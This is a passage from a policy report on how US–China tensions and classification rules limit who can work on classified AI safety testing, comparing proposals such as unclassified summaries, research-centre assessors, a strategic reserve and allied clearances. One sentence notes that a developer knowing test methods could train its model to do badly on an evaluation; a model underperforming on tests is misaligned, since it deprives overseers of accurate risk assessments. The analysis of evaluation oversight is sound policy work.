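Later studies dealt with this by comparing similar groups of scientists. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the investigations into undisclosed foreign support that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began in 2018. It compared 35,140 life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group published about 2 percent fewer papers in the main medical database, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 percent relative to the second group.

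By July 2021, only 214 scientists were publicly known to have been investigated, so most of this effect must have come from people whom the NIH never investigated. In interviews, several scientists said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese colleagues. China's pandemic travel restrictions could also have damaged these collaborations, but the decline began in 2019, before those restrictions.

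*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on federal funding. It matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had not worked with China. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the comparison group.

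Many of the scientists with Chinese co-authors changed their research topics, which reduced the loss of funding for some of them. Changing topics did not help scientists of Asian descent, junior researchers or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. The figure on publishing needs particular care when applied to AI, because Li and colleagues counted anyone with no papers for three years as having dropped out, and a computer scientist who joins a secretive AI company could easily meet that definition.

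Formal security rules may explain only part of the damage. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used public CVs and publication records and found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, and those who did were 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive. These changes began two years before the China Initiative. They also affected people with no professional ties to China, which Flynn and colleagues attribute to a hostile climate. The study inferred ethnicity from names, so it probably misclassified some people.

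The only one of these studies specific to AI is more reassuring. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers with first degrees from China who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference and were at US institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from about 79 to 92 percent. Those who left included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, so even a few departures can matter a great deal.

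Sheehan and Zhuang's result is compatible with Flynn and colleagues' because the two studies mostly cover different people. The 100 researchers were already established in America in 2019. A student in Beijing deciding where to do a doctorate has less to give up by staying in China, and Sheehan and Zhuang found signs that more such people were staying. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of leading researchers at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. China's own growth in AI would explain some of that shift even without American hostility.

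When scientists leave, the United States keeps some of the benefit of their work. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines which countries' patents cite research by people with American doctorates. The US share of those citations is 70 percent for scientists who stay and 50 percent for those who leave. The destination country's share rises from 2 to 10 percent.

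The country that gains a scientist may benefit in ways that patents don't capture. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises a 2026 working paper on elite scientists who returned to China. The quality of their local collaborators' research, measured by citations, rose about 8 percent in the year they worked together and roughly 15 percent three years later.

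### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Manhattan Project is the most famous case, but it is the weakest guide to recruiting AI researchers. Physicists who wanted to work on the bomb in 1943 had to accept the government's conditions, and most had a strong reason to do so because they feared Germany would build one first. AI safety researchers can do most of their work at private companies without a clearance, often for more money. Strict rules are therefore more likely to keep them out of classified testing than out of AI safety. Los Alamos in 2000 is a closer match because it was competing with technology companies for staff.

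Fermi and Szilard had also fled fascism and were very unlikely to take their skills to the other side. AI researchers, by contrast, can choose among employers in many countries, including China. Donovan notes that when the neuroscientist and Nobel laureate Ardem Patapoutian lost NIH funding in 2025, China offered him 20 years of support at any university in any city he chose. Leading AI researchers can probably expect similar offers.

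The finding most likely to apply to AI is that suspicion affects many more people than the rules do. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to two models for less than three weeks, but foreign researchers at every other lab heard about it. If they respond like the life scientists in Jia and colleagues' study, some will avoid sensitive subjects or turn down jobs even though no one has formally excluded them. The effect could be smaller because AI companies pay far better than universities and don't depend on federal grants.

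Small organisations will probably suffer most, as they did under the wartime secrecy orders. Security has high fixed costs. Donovan quotes a JASON estimate that access controls and security staff could roughly double the cost of a research programme that spends $1 million to $3 million a year. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small non-profit evaluator might have to give up other work to pay for it.

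The experience of cryptography supports openness more for some parts of AI safety than for others. Publishing a cipher lets friendly experts find its flaws before an enemy does, and the same is true of many methods for monitoring AI models or detecting deception. But publishing a hacking benchmark that contains working attacks lets any reader use them. The closest precedent for the NSA's benchmark is the Clipper algorithm, which a panel of five outsiders examined while it was still secret.

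AI also moves much faster than any of these fields did. Wartime secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average. A delay that set 1940s chemists back one round of follow-up work could leave AI safety researchers several generations of models behind. But many AI secrets go out of date sooner, so the government has less reason to keep them for decades.

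## Ways to keep researchers involved in classified work

Citizenship, a failed adjudication, the long wait for a decision, or the duty to keep quiet afterwards can keep a researcher out of classified AI testing. Priority processing would shorten the wait, and graduated vetting would let foreign staff keep working on their company's own secrets, but neither would let a non-citizen read the NSA's test results. Other proposals would either keep less of the work secret or give more people access to it.

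### Classifying less

The 2009 order on classification requires officials to mark each part of a document separately, so they don't have to classify a whole report because one page is dangerous. It also forbids them to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, or basic research that has no clear connection to national security. The government could therefore open up much of its AI testing without a new law.

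For the hacking benchmark, officials could publish the methods and general results, including the tools the model had, the number of attempts it got, how testers checked its work, and the share of tasks it completed in each broad category. They would keep the individual tasks secret, along with any unpatched software flaws and anything that reveals what intelligence agencies know about an adversary.

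Outside experts, including graduate students in any country, could find serious mistakes in a classified evaluation by reading its methods, without seeing the tasks. Suppose testers give a model one attempt at each task, and it succeeds 5 percent of the time. An attacker could let it try 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent, so the test would understate the risk.

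Agencies can also turn a secret need into an open research problem. An agency worried about hidden flaws in its AI models could fund research into better ways to find such flaws without revealing how it uses the models. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have announced AI Forge, a forum that might work this way. It is meant to connect AI companies and universities with "use cases surfaced by the intelligence community".

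The government has sent mixed signals about openness. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a Scale AI benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October. The White House wants these published "where appropriate", but the memorandum sets no publication date. But Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed news that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

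None of the four obstacles applies to material the government leaves unclassified, since people can read it without a clearance and criticise it in public. The main drawback is that deciding what to leave unclassified takes up the time of reviewers who understand both AI and the classification rules, and few people do. Outsiders still could not check whether the secret tasks were any good.

The security objection to publishing results is that individually harmless facts can be harmful in combination. If the NSA published scores for each type of attack, a foreign intelligence service would learn which American model was most worth stealing. A developer that knew the methods in detail could also train its model to do badly on the test. Officials could reduce both risks by using broad categories and holding back results until the developer had improved the model's safeguards.

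Time limits on classification would help too. The 2009 order requires officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classify something. For an AI test, the event could be the model's retirement, after which most of the results would interest only researchers.

### Unclassified summaries

Intelligence agencies already have a format for sharing the gist of a secret report. An analyst writes the full version and then, below a marked line, a version without the sources and methods. The agency can pass this "tearline" text to people with a lower clearance or none.

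A tearline could help a lab whose model can exploit a secret weakness in one make of router. The NSA might write that the model can take over some common network devices without help and succeeded in most attempts. Even if none of the lab's engineers had a clearance, they could then reproduce the problem with public router flaws and train the model to refuse such requests.

A useful summary would give the type of task, the number of tests, the success rate and the testers' confidence in the result. It should also disclose whether reviewers removed anything that would change the conclusion, as METR can when it reports on a company. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the summary is cautious or misleading. An inspector general or a few cleared outsiders could compare the summary with the classified version, but someone would have to give them that job.

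Unclassified summaries of classified tests cost little and let foreign staff and independent researchers discuss the findings freely. However, the agency that ran the test still decides what to include, and critics who doubt a summary cannot check it against the original.

Even a vague warning, such as a sentence about network devices, can help hackers work out where to look. The NSA may also want to keep using the flaw itself. But once a commercial model can find the flaw, anyone with access to the model may be able to find it too, so the NSA's secret might last only until the model's release.

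Sometimes the best answer is to get the flaw fixed. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and it published the rules in 2017. In January 2020 the NSA reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it and credited the agency. Once a flaw is fixed, the NSA would have much less reason to keep a related AI test result secret.

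### Research centres as assessors

A fellow introduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes using assessors who already have clearances. They would come from federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government. The fellow names four in a memo: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

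Under the proposal, officials would still write the classified benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign one of the centres to test it, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would run the tests on isolated computers and keep full logs. In a classified report, it would rate the model on each standard as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would then decide whether the model was a covered frontier model.

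The idea comes from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that the programme would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the low first-year figure is well above CAISI's funding for 2026. The centres would need 38 to 58 staff-years of work annually, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Pentagon buy from such centres. They could carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $1.3 million to $1.7 million, assuming the lower annual cost covers 15 evaluations and the higher covers 30.

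These are rough planning figures. The memo calls its staffing estimate hypothetical and suggests a one-year pilot if the Pentagon can't fund the full amount.

The main advantage is speed. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so the testing could start without waiting for hundreds of new clearances. Developers might also trust the results more, because the centres don't depend on AI companies for money and would apply the same tests to each company.

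But the proposal excludes non-citizens. It also does little to support public criticism, because the centres would report to the government in secret. The Pentagon could cheaply fix part of this second problem by requiring an unclassified summary of every report.

The centres are also less independent of the government than of the companies. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work, and the Center for Communications and Computing has long worked mainly for the NSA. According to the memo, the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but still a clear improvement on the NSA checking its own work.

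A bigger weakness is that the centres would apply the benchmark without being asked to judge it. If a task was badly designed, an assessor could follow the instructions perfectly and still get the wrong answer. Letting the centres review the benchmark before its first use would address the memo's complaint that nobody outside the agencies can catch mistakes.

The security objection is that more places would hold the secret tests and have access to unreleased models. GAO has separately raised concerns about weak oversight of such centres, contracts awarded without competition, and work that drifts beyond its original purpose. The memo's response is that these are problems of management and cost, not technical ability. That is fair, but weak oversight matters more when the work involves models that foreign governments want to steal.

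The government could also sign contracts with other organisations in advance. LawAI proposes "zero-hour" arrangements, in which experts stay on call and start work when an agency needs them. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, but an agency can then order work under it within a few weeks to two months. The contract could give a small independent evaluator the sponsor it lacks, but it would also make the evaluator financially dependent on an agency it might want to criticise.

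### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

Another approach is to clear outside experts before the government needs them. Memorandum 11 gave the Office of Personnel Management until 3 October to "initiate efforts" to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes the reserve's future members as "top non-governmental experts".

The reserve does not seem to be operating yet. On 1 December, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment site at scout.gov. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, summarises screenshots obtained by The Washington Sun. Volunteers would keep their ordinary jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies, including on where advanced models fail. An OPM spokesperson said staff had published the draft by mistake.

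According to Wolfram, applicants must be US citizens with security clearances. It is unclear whether they need a clearance before applying or whether the government would sponsor them after selection. If they need one before applying, the reserve would draw mostly on former officials and contractors and add few people to the small group of AI specialists who are cleared today.

In November 2025, LawAI proposed a similar reserve and wanted the government to sponsor members for clearances as soon as it chose them, so that the long wait would come before an emergency. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 500 people would cost at least $2.5 million. Pay, training and a permanent office would probably cost much more. LawAI also suggested joint exercises about twice a year, because former officials warned that volunteers from different organisations often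 work badly together in a crisis.

There are no published rules on whether reserve members may speak publicly about AI. Those admitted to intelligence compartments would normally have to accept prepublication review, and any member could lose their clearance after criticising the government. A researcher might therefore accept a lifelong duty of secrecy for a few weeks of unpaid work. That is not worthwhile for someone whose career depends on publishing, unless the reserve promises in writing that members can keep commenting on unclassified matters.

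Conflicts of interest are the other unsolved problem. Members would probably be special government employees, who are temporary and can usually work up to 130 days a year. Officials say volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. If an OpenAI model caused the emergency, the reserve could not use the OpenAI staff who knew it best. It could ask an Anthropic engineer, but that person might own shares in Anthropic, a direct competitor, and OpenAI might not want them to see its trade secrets.

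LawAI suggests keeping members away from certain information, granting exceptions case by case, and settling these arrangements before a crisis. It also warns that employers may not want to lend their best people during a crisis, when those people are most valuable. Dan Meyer, a lawyer quoted by Wolfram, said of such volunteer arrangements, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult".

The security objections are serious. Members would return to commercial AI companies knowing state secrets, which they could use without meaning to. Clearing people for an emergency that may never happen also fits poorly with the rule that access should follow a demonstrated, foreseeable need. A list of the country's cleared AI experts would also be valuable to foreign spies. In 2015, OPM disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

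A reserve also can't replace permanent staff. Wolfram reports that Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a temporary "band aid", and notes that more than a thousand people have left CISA. Volunteers can explain how a model works, but agencies still need employees who know which agency systems it could damage.

### Foreign experts and allied clearances

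Wider use of Limited Access Authorizations is the only proposal for admitting more people to classified work that includes non-citizens. These authorizations cover only material classified Secret or below. To admit a foreign specialist to the NSA's most sensitive tests, the government would have to expand what an authorization can cover, and officials would object that the home country could still pressure the specialist.

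Sharing between governments can extend access to researchers cleared by an allied country. The United States does not convert an ally's clearance into an American one, but it can accept the ally's written assurance that a person is cleared to a certain level. The American agency that owns the information then decides whether to release it to that country. The NSA and its Five Eyes partners have exchanged intelligence this way for decades.

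A British tester with Developed Vetting at the AI Security Institute could in principle receive NSA material that a British engineer at a San Francisco lab could not, even if the engineer had a Limited Access Authorization. This is because an agreement between governments covers the tester, while the engineer is a foreign employee of a private company.

This can work even for very sensitive subjects. Since 1958, an agreement between the United States and Britain has allowed their scientists to exchange secret information about nuclear weapon design. A similar agreement on AI could let British specialists help write and check the NSA's hacking tests. It would avoid a second background investigation, but it would leave out researchers from China, India and other countries with less close ties to the United States. The British testers would also have to keep what they saw secret.

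The security objection to sharing is that an ally can clear the wrong person, as Britain did with Klaus Fuchs. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold Five Eyes secrets to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. Allies face the same risk from Americans. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took large numbers of secret British documents as well as American ones in 2013. Sharing increases the damage that one disloyal person in any of the countries can do, so the NSA might reasonably share a few tests and withhold the rest.

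Allied institutes can also test models together without using classified information. In late 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. Joint tests can include more people than any American institution could by itself because the British institute has open hiring. An Indian researcher who cannot work for CAISI could contribute from London.

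Joint testing requires the developer's permission and sometimes the US government's, as it did under the export controls of June 2026. Under Memorandum 11, the State Department must plan how to share findings with allies, but only findings about foreign AI. An agreement that protected joint tests from sudden export controls would probably help British testers more than another clearance would.

Officials could object that foreign staff would handle unreleased American models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. The institutes could reduce this risk by leaving the model on the developer's computers and giving testers access for a limited time. The developer could then log what the testers did and cut off access if something went wrong.

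### Comparing the proposals

The table shows which obstacles each proposal removes. A "Yes" for open methods and summaries applies only to information the government decides to release.

| Proposal | Citizenship | Adjudication | Waiting | Silence | Cost | Main security objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open methods and general results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviewers' time | Harmless facts can add up |
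| Unclassified summaries | Yes | Yes | Mostly; someone must write them | Yes | Reviewers' time | A vague warning can still help attackers |
| Research centres as assessors | No | No, but uses people who have passed | Mostly | No | $30–75 million in the first year, then $20–50 million a year | More places hold tests and models |
| Strategic Reserve | No | No | Yes, if members are cleared in advance | No | Over $5,000 per new Top Secret clearance, plus running costs | Members take secrets back to AI companies |
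| More Limited Access Authorizations | Partly, up to Secret | No | No | No | Investigations and paperwork | Foreign governments can press their citizens |
| Allied clearances | For some allied citizens | The ally decides | Probably | No | No public estimate | An ally may clear a spy |
| Joint unclassified testing | Yes, through the allied institute | No formal clearance needed | Mostly | Partly; company secrets remain | No public estimate | Foreign staff handle unreleased models |
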